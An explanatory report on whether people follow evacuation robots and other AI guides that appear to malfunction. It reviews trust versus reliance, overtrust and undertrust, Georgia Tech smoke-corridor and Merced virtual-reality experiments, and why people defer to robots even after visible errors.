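# Trusting AI systems that appear to malfunction in emergencies and other safety-critical settings

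## What does it mean to trust a machine that appears to malfunction?

An evacuation guide is any machine that directs people to safety in an emergency, such as a mobile robot, an exit sign with changeable arrows or a phone app. These machines sometimes break down, or look broken when they are working. Either way, people nearby have to decide, often within seconds, whether to follow the machine's directions.

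Suppose a small wheeled robot leads a visitor to a meeting room in an unfamiliar office building. On the way, it takes a wrong turn, stops and doubles back. A few minutes later, an alarm sounds and smoke drifts along the corridor. The robot points down a passage she has never walked, and the door she came in by is behind her.

A robot's wrong turn gives an evacuee reason to doubt it, but it may have heat sensors and a floor plan, and she has neither. Experiments suggest that she will probably follow it, though following a robot is different from trusting it. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) summarise their earlier work, including a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech with smoke machines, as showing that people tend to follow the robot regardless of its earlier mistakes.

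### Trust and reliance

Many robotics researchers use the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her reach a goal when she is unsure of the outcome and has something to lose. Both conditions matter, because the robot's pointing would be just one more piece of information if the visitor knew the building well, and a wrong turn would only delay her by a minute if the alarm were a drill.

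Reliance means acting on the machine's guidance, whatever the person says or feels about it. Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They link the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. The visitor may believe that the robot is lost, feel uneasy about it, and intend to go back the way she came, but follow the robot after finding thick smoke on that route. Her questionnaire answers would indicate low trust, even though video from the corridor would show her following the robot.

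In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), participants met a home companion robot that either worked properly or visibly malfunctioned. The robot then made odd requests, such as asking them to pour orange juice on a plant. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they did what it asked about as often, and 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice. Compliance depended more on the kind of request, particularly whether its effects could be undone, than on whether the robot malfunctioned. Nobody was in danger and the stakes were low, so the results can't be used to estimate how many people would comply in an evacuation. They are good evidence, though, that people may still obey a robot they trust less.

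*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust and dependence, and also found that the correlation across people was on average "quite low". People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. But this correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show whether one person will follow automation less as her own trust falls.

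A recent Army study suggests that workload, rather than trust, may influence how people use automation. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators perform four simulated flight tasks at once. Each task had optional automation, which was 70 percent reliable in some trials and 90 percent in others. Aviators who were generally inclined to trust technology also reported more trust in this system, but neither measure of trust predicted how much they used it. The busier they were, however, the more readily they accepted a prompt to switch the automation on. With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use, and its participants were trained aviators in a simulator, not frightened visitors evacuating a building. Still, evacuees are also very busy,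 and that probably has some effect on them.

Evacuation experiments should therefore measure both what people say about a robot and whether they follow it. Wagner and colleagues designed their virtual-reality set-up to do so. The robot first tells participants that they may leave by any exit and has them lead it out of a building through an exit they choose, so that following it later is a real choice. It then makes two obvious navigation errors on a tour of another building. Participants answer survey questions about the robot before the emergency begins. The robot then leads them away from clearly marked exits while the system tracks whether they follow and for how long. The data can show when someone rates the robot poorly but still follows it.

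### Too much and too little

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In an earlier review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had named the corresponding behaviors, using "misuse" for relying on a machine too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. Later writers often combine the two sets of terms. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) attributes misuse to overtrust and disuse to undertrust, and *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024) describes people who overtrust robots as relying on them when they should not.

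Wagner's usage is better for fires, because smoke harms people who walk into it regardless of how they would have answered a questionnaire. In this usage, overtrust means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, given the alternatives. Undertrust means rejecting its guidance when following it would have been the better choice. Considering the alternatives is essential because a robot that picks the right corridor seven times in ten is a poor guide for someone standing under a lit exit sign, but may be a very good one for someone lost in the dark.

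Undertrust gets less attention in robot research, but false alarms are an obvious source of it. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which designers make more likely when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a detector never misses a fire but goes off needlessly on one day in 200. In a building that has one fire every ten years, the occupants will hear about 18 false alarms for each real one. If they stay at their desks during the real one, they are undertrusting the detector, even though their experience gave them good reason to ignore it.

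Calibrated trust also has to be specific. Lee and See separate trust in a machine's individual functions from trust in the machine as a whole. They also separate trust that follows the machine's abilities from moment to moment from trust that changes only over the long run. The visitor can learn something about the robot's navigation from its wrong turn, but little about its smoke detector. And a robot that found its way perfectly all morning may be useless once smoke fills the building, so a visitor with calibrated trust would trust it less by then, even if she had never seen it err.

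Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, is one cause of overtrust. In a corridor, it would mean not looking for the exit sign because the robot is already moving. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes harms including false legal accusations and deaths to this tendency. People can also overtrust a robot after checking carefully, if they weigh the signs and still wrongly judge that it can lead them out.

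### Looking faulty and being faulty

So far "malfunction" has covered both a real fault and the appearance of one. They come apart, which gives four situations.

| | The machine looks sound | The machine looks faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is sound** | A robot leads people along a short, clear corridor to a marked exit. | A sign points people away from the nearest exit, because fire will make that exit deadly before they reach it. |
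| **The machine is faulty** | A robot rolls steadily towards a stairwell that its map shows as open, though debris now blocks it. | A robot circles, backs into a wall and then points into a room with no way out. |

The visitor can see which column she is in. What she needs to know is the row.

Engineers are building exit signs that can point people away from the nearest exit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its partners have developed Safe Step, a route-finding model that can control electronic exit displays. NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires* (2026) gives the example of a fire in a room across the hallway, with a little smoke in the hallway. A conventional program sends the occupant across to the closest exit. Safe Step forecasts that this exit will be extremely dangerous by the time she reaches it, so it sends her to a more distant one at the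 other end. She sees hardly any smoke, a usable door close by, and a sign directing her away from it. The sign looks broken to her, and anyone who has learned to distrust strange guidance will wrongly ignore it.

The robot heading for the blocked stairwell is the reverse case. Engineers call this a silent failure, meaning a fault that gives the user no visible sign. The robot's smooth movement and steady voice are evidence that its motors and loudspeaker work, but not that the stairwell is clear.

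An apparent malfunction is still some evidence that a robot is unreliable, because robots with bad maps get lost more often than robots with good ones. How strong that evidence is depends on the cause. The visitor's robot may have a perfect map if it turned back because a cleaning trolley was in its way. But if it mistook one floor for another, she should expect its next direction to be wrong too.

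### How a guide works, and where it breaks

An evacuation guide has to sense the danger, choose a route, attract attention and give directions. Each of these jobs can go wrong separately.

*AI로봇이 불도 끈다…사족보행로봇·저상형 소방차 시연 현장 가보니* (송, 2026) reports from a demonstration at Seoul's fire academy, where a four-legged robot searched a subway training hall in smoke so thick that it hid the ticket gates. The robot carried a thermal camera, a detector for eight gases, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light to build a three-dimensional picture. Smoke affects thermal cameras less, but it scatters visible and laser light, so dense smoke can block an ordinary camera's view or register on lidar as a solid wall.

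Even perfect sensors only cover what is in view, and the rest of the map is memory or guesswork. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) simulates rescue robots on a grid. Before a robot's first scan, its map holds a zero for every square, which means passable and not on fire. Squares that it has scanned and left behind keep their old readings, however old they are. A separate confidence score, between 0 and 1, tracks how good the information is. Each scan raises the score from *c* to *c* + *η*(1 − *c*), where *η* is the quality of the scan, and each step out of sight lowers it by a fixed amount. With a scan quality of 0.8 and a loss of 0.05 per step, a corridor scanned for the first time starts at 0.8 and drops to zero after 16 steps, but the map still shows no fire there. A route planner that used the map and ignored the confidence score would be as likely to send people down that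 corridor as down one the robot could currently see.

The simulation also assumes that its robots always have their exact position and detect any fire in view without error. A real robot in smoke can't rely on either, and a robot that has lost track of its position will give wrong directions even if its map is perfect.

The route depends on what the planner minimises. Conventional programs look for the shortest safe path under present conditions. Safe Step minimises the fractional effective dose, which is the total toxic gas a person breathes along the way as a share of the dose that would incapacitate them. If the short route takes one minute through smoke that would overcome a person in four, and the long route takes three minutes through air that would take 100, the doses are 0.25 and 0.03, so the long route gives a much lower dose. Relying on a forecast also introduces new ways to fail.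 Safe Step was trained on simulated fires and, once in a building, would depend on live sensor readings. If the fire destroys the sensors, or somebody has chained the far exit shut, the model can send people the long way with no benefit.

The guide then has to get people's attention and keep it. A fire alarm can drown out its voice, smoke can hide its lights, and a robot that drives ahead too fast will lose the person behind it. In simulations, Dimša and colleagues compared a robot that led continuously with one that approached or led depending on how the victim responded. The adaptive robot rescued more victims, but the study detected no improvement in their trust, and deaths did not fall. The researchers wrote the victims' behaviour themselves, so the result is at most suggestive, but it fits the human studies in which guidance can make people more likely to follow a robot without making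 them trust it more.

Directions can fail even when the route is right. The Seoul robot announced that the area was dangerous and told the person to move immediately in a safe direction, which doesn't help someone who can't see which direction is safe. 동아일보's *소방관 옆 든든한 동료 될 ‘무인 소방로봇’* (2026), covering the same event, describes the man, a fire department employee playing a trapped citizen, getting out by following the robot's light as well as its voice.

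The worst faults start early in this sequence because they are harder to notice. Everyone in the corridor can tell when a robot's loudspeaker is broken. But if the robot plans its route on an outdated map and its lights, voice and wheels all work, it will lead people the wrong way clearly, audibly and without hesitation.

### From research to use

Engineers have been working on evacuation robots since at least 2009. *Coordinated Autonomous Drones for Human-Centered Fire Evacuation in Partially Observable Urban Environments* (2025) cites a conference paper from that year, *Portable fire evacuation guide robot system*. In 2024, Wagner still described evacuation robots as machines that "may one day" help to save lives.

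By late 2026 fire services had robots, but mostly for other work. Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles fire department values its machines chiefly for keeping crews out of places they might not survive. Fox News' *Robot firefighters enter burning buildings first* describes a vehicle, built by Hyundai with South Korea's National Fire Agency, that goes in ahead of the crew, sprays water and sends back video. People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026) reports that robotic dogs located trapped people through thick smoke at a national contest in October 2026, though on a contest course rather than in a real fire.

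The Seoul robot, which the city is bringing into service, comes closest to the visitor's situation because it speaks to members of the public and shows them the way out. But an officer at the demonstration explained that people operate it remotely, so anyone who follows it is also trusting a firefighter they cannot see.

Autonomous guides remain in the laboratory. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) addresses one small part of the job, using a Toyota service robot that must determine when to lead people through a doorway and when to let them pass. Some researchers doubt that robots should lead at all. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites legal liability, ethical concerns and the danger of people following a broken robot as reasons for robots only to keep out of evacuees' way.

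Exit signs that can change their arrows may reach the public sooner than robots. According to NIST, they are already being tested in some buildings with networked sensors, although Safe Step handles only single-storey floor plans so far. None of these machines has a public record of guiding people through real fires, so researchers have to stage emergencies to study what people do when a guide goes wrong.

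## Do people follow an evacuation robot that has already made mistakes?

In staged emergencies, nearly everyone who has met an evacuation robot in person has followed it, including people it had led in circles a few minutes earlier. People who met one in a browser game were much less likely to follow it after it made a mistake. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner, who worked together at Georgia Tech, ran most of these experiments. They had expected people in a real corridor to behave like the game's players.

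### Fires on a screen

*Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* (Robinette and Howard, 2012) describes how 15 volunteers each explored a virtual shopping mall seven times on their own computers. They walked each time from the front doors to a spot near the back, where smoke filled the view and a warning to evacuate appeared. In six of the seven runs, a robot then pointed the way to one of three exits.

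All 15 volunteers followed the robot in at least two runs, and five followed it in all six. The researchers had expected hardly anyone to follow it every time. The robot often passed a nearby exit on its way to a more distant one, and four volunteers wrote that they stopped trusting it because of this. It was going where the researchers had sent it, though. They had not programmed it to make mistakes, so the experiment can't show how people respond to one. Six volunteers said that they had followed it only until they knew the building. The volunteers were all male students, and some had probably lost interest by the seventh fire.

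In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) paid online workers to find the exit of a virtual maze, laid out like an office, and let them choose whether to have a robot guide them. The researchers had the robot either go straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wander for 90 seconds before finding it, or drive to the wrong corner and stop. Everyone then got a new maze and chose again whether to use the robot. In one version of the experiment, a quick exit earned a bonus of a dollar, which shrank to nothing after 90 seconds. In the other, the researchers asked participants to act as they would in a real emergency, and participants "survived" only if they got out within a minute.

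The researchers kept recruiting until 30 people had used each kind of robot in each version. This is how many of them chose the robot again for the second maze:

| What the robot did in the first maze | Chose it again for money | Chose it again to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the exit | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Wandered, then found the exit | 21 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Stopped in the wrong corner | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

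When only money was at stake, the robot's failure made little difference to people's choices, and that difference could be due to chance. Here too, reliance did not always mean trust, as 20 of the 60 people whose robot had failed chose it again without saying that they trusted it. In the emergency version, about half of the people whose robot had failed abandoned it. People playing to survive were also warier from the start. In the first maze, 70 percent of them accepted the robot's help, compared with 85 percent of those playing for money.

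Many people still chose a robot again after it had failed them. A robot that needed 90 seconds to find the exit could not get anyone out in 60, so anyone who stayed with it "died", yet half of its 30 users chose it again. Some people who went back to a failed robot thought that it would do better next time, or that a bad guide was better than none. Thirteen of the 31 mentioned curiosity, which is unlikely to matter much in a real fire.

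The drop also depended on people noticing that the robot had failed. In pilot studies, the researchers tried a robot that circled an obstacle, one that searched everywhere except the right place, and one that kept driving into a wall just short of the exit. They abandoned these behaviours because participants took too long to realise that anything was wrong, or never did. Some followed the endlessly searching robot for more than 15 minutes. The 50 percent drop therefore comes from failures that the researchers chose because they were easy to recognise.

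In both maze experiments, the robot failed at a task and then attempted the same task again. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested a failure that came before the emergency, like that of the robot that gets lost while taking a visitor to a meeting. The maze experiments came first but took longer to publish. A robot led online participants through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or after circling another room. The researchers asked participants whether the robot had done a good job, then announced a fire and gave them 30 seconds to leave by any route they liked. The robot pointed towards an unmarked exit, while a marked exit was about as far away and its sign was clearly visible.

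In the emergency, 71 percent of the 56 people whose robot had gone directly to the meeting room followed it, compared with 24 percent of the 58 whose robot had wandered. Across all versions of this experiment, 149 people did not follow the robot. Of these, 126 took the marked exit nearby, and only five failed to get out.

Six more groups, of 25 to 41 people each, had the wandering robot in tests of trust repair, which is what a machine says or does after an error to restore trust. An apology or a promise to do better, shown in a speech bubble above the robot, had no detectable effect when it appeared right after the detour, but when it appeared during the emergency, people followed the robot about as often as the one that had made no mistake. The message "This exit is closer" also worked during the emergency, although the two exits were about equally far away and nobody checked the claim.

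These effects are probably inflated. The researchers excluded people who could not recall the robot's message, so they compared attentive readers with control groups that received no message and could not be screened this way. Still, a single sentence at the right moment seems to have persuaded many people to follow the robot again, even though it had become no better at finding its way.

### Smoke in a real corridor

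*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) treats following a robot as a gamble. The risk is the loss a person would suffer if the robot failed, multiplied by the probability that it will fail, and she follows if that risk is below what she will accept. Suppose she would lose 100 points if the robot failed and will accept a risk of 20. She follows a robot that she expects to fail one time in ten, because the risk is 10, but not one that she expects to fail half the time, because the risk is 50. From this model and the on-screen results, the group predicted that people in real buildings would also stop following a robot that had just got lost. The model treats refusing to follow as safe, which may not be true in a fire.

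Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested the prediction with 26 people from Georgia Tech. They paid each participant $10 and did not mention an emergency. Participants thought they were there to follow a robot to a meeting room, read an article about navigation and fill in a survey. The robot led 13 of them directly to the room, but for the other 13 it first went round in circles in a nearby room. An experimenter was controlling it by hand.

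While the participant was reading, the researchers filled the corridor with harmless artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. She opened the door and found the robot outside, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. An exit sign marked the way she had come in, which was in another direction.

All 26 followed the robot, even though the familiar entrance was available. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor for *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that the team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not 100 percent. The result was more surprising because people in real emergencies sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for a more familiar entrance, as the Georgia Tech Research Institute noted when it announced the findings.

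All 13 people followed the robot that had wandered, but the group is too small to exclude a true rate of 75 percent. If one person in four would refuse to follow such a robot, 13 people in a row would still follow it about one time in 40. The result does exclude the 24 percent rate from the virtual office. At that rate, the chance of getting 13 out of 13 would be about one in a hundred million, so luck doesn't explain the difference between the two experiments.

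Robinette, Li and colleagues then tested 16 more participants to look for a failure bad enough to stop people from following the robot. Five saw the robot break down on the way to the meeting room and heard that it was broken, then met it again in the smoke. Another five had a robot that could not move. The last six had a robot that pointed into a dark room with no visible way out.

Robinette gave R&D Magazine (2016) the totals for all 42 participants: 37 followed the robot's directions, 2 waited beside it for further instructions and 3 left through the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so of the 16 extra participants, 11 must have followed it, 2 waited and 3 left. The number who left is one lower in the 2018 article, but the difference is unimportant. Most of the six who faced the dark room did not go back the way they had come, although that way was safe.

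In a real fire, the two people who waited beside the robot would have been little safer than those who followed it, because they would have been standing in smoke next to a machine that could no longer help them. According to The Christian Science Monitor, only errors the robot made during the emergency itself deterred anyone from following it. The groups had only five or six people each, so this result is worth investigating but too weak to rely on.

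A later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation*, suggests how readily people follow a robot that offers to lead them out. The 2023 study, on which Wagner also worked, set off a smoke alarm around 112 people who were not expecting one, some of them alone and some in groups. The robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28 percent went with it. (No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage. It fits 101 out of 106, so a few people probably dropped out of the count.)

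If about 95 percent of people will follow a robot to an inconvenient exit anyway, good behavior by the robot can hardly raise that rate. The 2016 experiment could therefore only have shown that bad behavior lowers it, and with 13 people in the group, it would have detected a large drop but could easily have missed a small one.

### Into danger in virtual reality

Physical evacuations are difficult and expensive to stage, so Wagner and colleagues had moved to virtual reality by 2022. One of their collaborators was Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) add that an ethics board has to approve any sham emergency, and that a convincing one might accidentally endanger participants. Virtual reality lets researchers simulate threats that no ethics board would allow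 them to stage physically. Holbrook and colleagues told participants that emergencies might occur, and had robots, some more humanlike than others, lead them towards an active shooter.

Holbrook's lab simulates fires with heat, smoke, sound and the smell of burning, and shootings with blood and screaming, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*. In one of the lab's studies, more than half of the participants delayed leaving because the robot had told them to stay. An experiment that only counted who walked behind the robot wouldn't measure this form of reliance.

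The Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reports that nearly three in five participants in the lab's experiment followed a robot into mortal danger after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes. Holbrook's team has also found that people are more likely to follow humanlike robots than mechanical-looking ones, so a robot's appearance may lead people to follow it even when it navigates badly.

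A smaller share of participants followed the robot at Merced (three in five) than at Georgia Tech (26 out of 26), but the Merced result is arguably more worrying because following the robot there was plainly the wrong choice. In Georgia Tech's main experiment, the robot pointed towards a real exit. Participants who followed it passed up a more familiar way out, but nothing in front of them suggested that the robot's route was dangerous. Two in five participants at Merced did refuse to follow the robot, though we can't tell from that figure alone whether its earlier mistakes or the danger ahead put them off.

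### Were the participants playing along?

People who suspect that a fire is staged may follow a robot because they assume the experiment requires it, a possibility the Georgia Tech researchers raised themselves. In 2018, Wagner and colleagues reported that several participants had explained away the danger as part of the experiment, while others had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Wagner notes in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. The researchers also told The Christian Science Monitor that participants were mostly young students and might have been polite or keen to finish the experiment.

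Participants were asked afterwards whether they had trusted the robot, and 81 percent agreed that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their trust from what they had just done, so their answers add little evidence beyond the video of them following the robot.

The researchers replied, in part, that people followed the robot whether or not they had found the emergency realistic. This reply is weaker than it sounds because everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so no rating could distinguish followers from non-followers. And if most participants found the emergency unconvincing, there were few convinced people to compare them with.

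The group's own browser experiments are better evidence that knowing the danger is fake doesn't by itself make people obey a robot. Participants at home knew that the fire in their browser window wasn't real, yet only 24 percent followed the wandering robot through the virtual office. The Merced participants also knew that they were wearing headsets, and about two in five refused.

Politeness is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because the browser experiments had no researcher nearby whose study participants might not want to spoil. The best evidence against it comes from people who did not know they were in a study. In a 2017 experiment described by Wagner and colleagues, Booth and colleagues sent a robot to the locked doors of a student dormitory to ask passers-by to let it in. When it was disguised as a food-delivery robot, about 80 percent of people who were alone let it in. Fifteen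 participants thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in.

The dormitory robot had not malfunctioned and no alarm was ringing, so this is only an analogy for an evacuation. But the students didn't know a researcher was involved, so they couldn't have been deferring to one. They did what the robot asked despite a specific fear about it, which was much worse than thinking it had taken a wrong turn. They may have complied out of politeness to the robot, but that wouldn't make the result an artefact of the laboratory, because people would be just as polite to a robot in a real building.

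The narrow sample remains a problem. The 2016 participants came from a single technical university, where students may be more comfortable with robots than the people who would meet one in a hospital or a hotel. The online workers were more varied and behaved very differently, but they were also playing a game at home, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the people and how much from the task.

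The 2016 result may also reflect a general tendency to follow guides, whether human or robot. None of these experiments replaced the robot with a person who had just got lost. People in emergencies readily accept directions, so a security guard who took a wrong turn on the way to the meeting room might also have had 13 followers out of 13.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, came closest to a human comparison by setting a robot against a crowd. In their simulation, a robot that had earlier taken a figure-eight route sent participants one way while animated human figures moved another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. The experiment shows that a flawed robot can still influence evacuees when other people are going a different way. Because the crowd was not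 acting as a guide and had made no earlier mistakes, the experiment leaves open whether people would forgive a flawed human guide as easily.

The objection that participants were playing along therefore has some merit. Playing along probably explains part of the 100 percent, which is a good reason not to use that figure to predict what people would do in a real fire. But the objection is a much weaker defense of the group's original idea that one visible mistake would be enough to make people stop following the robot.

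### Everyone in one experiment, three in five in another

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Georgia Tech and Merced. If three in five people were willing to follow a robot that had got lost, the probability that all 13 people in the Georgia Tech group would follow it is about 0.1 percent.

Virtual reality is probably not the main reason either. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a pre-registered study (one whose plan the researchers fixed in advance) that repeated a physical robot evacuation in virtual reality. In both settings, participants followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them past closer, familiar exits to a distant one. Participants' exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were closely matched across the two settings.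 But the study did not compare a robot that had made mistakes with one that had not, so an earlier mistake could still influence people more in virtual reality than in a physical building.

The destination of the robot's route seems a likelier reason for the difference. In the main Georgia Tech experiment the route led to an ordinary exit, while at Merced it led to something that could kill the participant. When the Georgia Tech researchers gave people stronger reasons for doubt, including a robot that pointed into a dark room, their results moved closer to Merced's. Of the 16 extra participants, 11 followed the robot, or about two in three. The sample is tiny and mixes three kinds of failure, but the two laboratories' results may differ less than their headline figures suggest.

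Participants also had different expectations. The people at Georgia Tech had come to read an article and fill in a survey. Holbrook and colleagues had warned their participants that an emergency might occur, which gave them a reason to look for the exits beforehand.

Knowing that there is a choice may matter even more. In the Georgia Tech corridor, few people noticed the exit sign, and most focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede that some may not have realised they could go elsewhere, in which case following the robot was hardly a decision to trust it. The virtual experiments made the choice much more obvious. In the browser office, the researchers told participants they could take any path, and the exit sign was on the screen. The virtual-reality set-up from 2022 begins by letting participants choose their own way out of a building. This would help explain why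 the browser office and the real corridor gave such different results, even though the robot made the same kind of mistake at the same point in both.

In the browser office, the researchers asked participants just before the alarm whether the robot had done a good job, which could also have turned people against it. Only 36 percent of those who had followed the wandering robot said yes. In the corridor, participants had an article to read between the robot's mistake and the smoke. Most of them remembered the mistake when the researchers asked about it later, but they may not have been thinking about it when the alarm went off.

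No experiment has varied the danger, the warning and the awareness of other exits one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgment. Robinette and colleagues said in 2017 that they could not tell whether people's behaviour in the virtual or the physical experiments was closer to what they would do in a real emergency. The answer probably depends on the emergency. A visitor who isn't expecting a fire, hasn't looked for the exits and sees a robot pointing down an ordinary passage is in much the same position as the people at Georgia Tech, and she will probably follow it. If she can see flames at the end of the passage, the Merced figure is the better estimate, and she is much more likely to refuse, though the chance is still below 50%.

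## Why do people keep following, and what makes them stop?

All 26 people in the main Georgia Tech experiment followed the robot, and the researchers could only guess why. In an announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), they suggested that the robot may have become an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under time pressure.

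Authority is only one possible reason people keep following a robot. Fear may narrow their attention until they notice only the robot. They may feel that the robot, or whoever sent it, is responsible for the result. They may like a robot that behaves like a person. Or they may assume that it has information it hasn't shown them, such as a map of the building.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and few experiments have tried to separate them. The evidence is strongest that people follow because they assume the robot knows more than they do. The evidence is weakest for fear, which is a serious gap because fear is a large part of the difference between a fire and a laboratory task.

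### Following orders

The home robot that asked people to pour orange juice on a plant made three other odd requests, according to *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015). Each participant came for lunch at a supposed friend's house and found only the friend's robot at home. It asked them to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour the juice, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it supplied. Some participants had already seen the robot carry out the wrong command and drive the wrong way.

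Participants rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but did what it asked about as often as they did for the working one. The University of Hertfordshire's press release, *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, says that 89.4 percent of participants followed the instructions. That figure matches 143 of the 160 requests the robot made (four to each of 40 people), but it doesn't match any whole number of participants. Thirteen people refused to pour the juice, so if the figure counts requests, participants refused the other three requests only four times in total.

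The researchers then asked the 40 participants to explain their behaviour. Twenty-six gave answers that the researchers classed as "autopilot", meaning they said they had just taken orders or followed instructions blindly. Eight mentioned the experiment or said that they wouldn't normally behave like this, and six expressed regret. One answer could fall into several classes. A few participants brought up Stanley Milgram, the psychologist whose participants obeyed an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks.

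These answers are the most direct support for the authority explanation, but they don't show whose authority participants were responding to. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer, so they may have been obeying a person through it. People could follow an evacuation robot for the same reason, since a visitor who meets one in a hospital corridor will presumably assume that the hospital put it there and wants her to follow it.

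Participants used more judgment than the word "autopilot" suggests, though. Salem and colleagues found that compliance depended on whether people could undo the effects of a request. About a third of the participants refused to pour orange juice into soil, which can't be undone the way throwing letters in a bin can. People who were simply obeying, or who had handed all responsibility to the robot, would have had little reason to care about the difference. People also tend to say "I was only following instructions" when they are embarrassed by what they have done, so some participants may have shifted the responsibility only afterwards.

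Perhaps the ratings fell without compliance falling too because the robot's faults had little to do with its requests. A robot that drives the wrong way can still pass on a message correctly, and a guest might suppose that the friend really did want the letters thrown out. The study also had only 40 people, divided between two versions of the robot, so it would probably have missed anything but a large difference in compliance.

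### A robot that guesses

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when a robot contradicts them. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had.

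After participants answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its own opinion. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them at random in half of the rounds, whether or not they were right. It had told them at the start that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. Nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been correct.

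The researchers ran the experiment first with students in a laboratory and then with a broader group online:

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identification was correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification was correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

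People almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed with them, but most did when it disagreed. Their accuracy dropped by about 20 percentage points, which left the online group less accurate than random guessing. The drop was this large because participants were right about two times in three on their own, so those who switched when the robot contradicted them at random were usually giving up a correct answer.

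Few people could have distinguished the random robot from an excellent one by how often it disagreed with them, though Holbrook and colleagues say one might have expected people to disregard a robot that admitted it could be wrong and then disagreed with them half the time. A robot with 90 percent accuracy that judged each photograph independently would still have disagreed with a person of 72 percent accuracy in about four rounds out of 12, because the person would often have been wrong. The random robot disagreed in six.

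The robot's fault was therefore a silent failure. The experiment shows that people trust a machine a lot before they know anything about its record, but not how much of that trust remains after a visible mistake, such as getting lost.

People's belief that the robot was better at the task than they were helps explain why they followed it. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 on average, and their own at 2.85. The more capable they thought the robot was compared with themselves, the more often they switched to its answer. Switching was sensible given that belief, since the more capable judge is more likely to be right, but they were mistaken in thinking that the robot was more capable.

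Holbrook and colleagues take these ratings as evidence that people switched at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not simply out of deference to authority. But participants gave the ratings after the task, when someone who had changed her mind six times because of the robot had a reason to call it intelligent. Similarly, most people at Georgia Tech said that they must have trusted the robot, since they had followed it.

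The confidence scores are better evidence, because participants gave the first score before hearing the robot's opinion. In the laboratory, people who later kept their answer had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who later switched. The online figures were almost the same. People would produce this pattern if they followed the robot to get better information. Authority alone would not obviously produce it, since an order applies equally to people who are sure of themselves and people who are not. A search for better information would also explain why some volunteers in the first virtual shopping mall followed the robot only until they knew the building.

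Like the lunch guests who wouldn't pour the juice, participants seem to have felt responsible for irreversible harm, but not responsible enough to ignore the robot. They were less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the other way round. If they had felt that the robot would bear the blame for killing, the direction of the change should have mattered less. The robot had told them that the decisions were theirs, and most still deferred to it. Without a comparison group that heard no such reminder, we can't tell whether it made them more careful.

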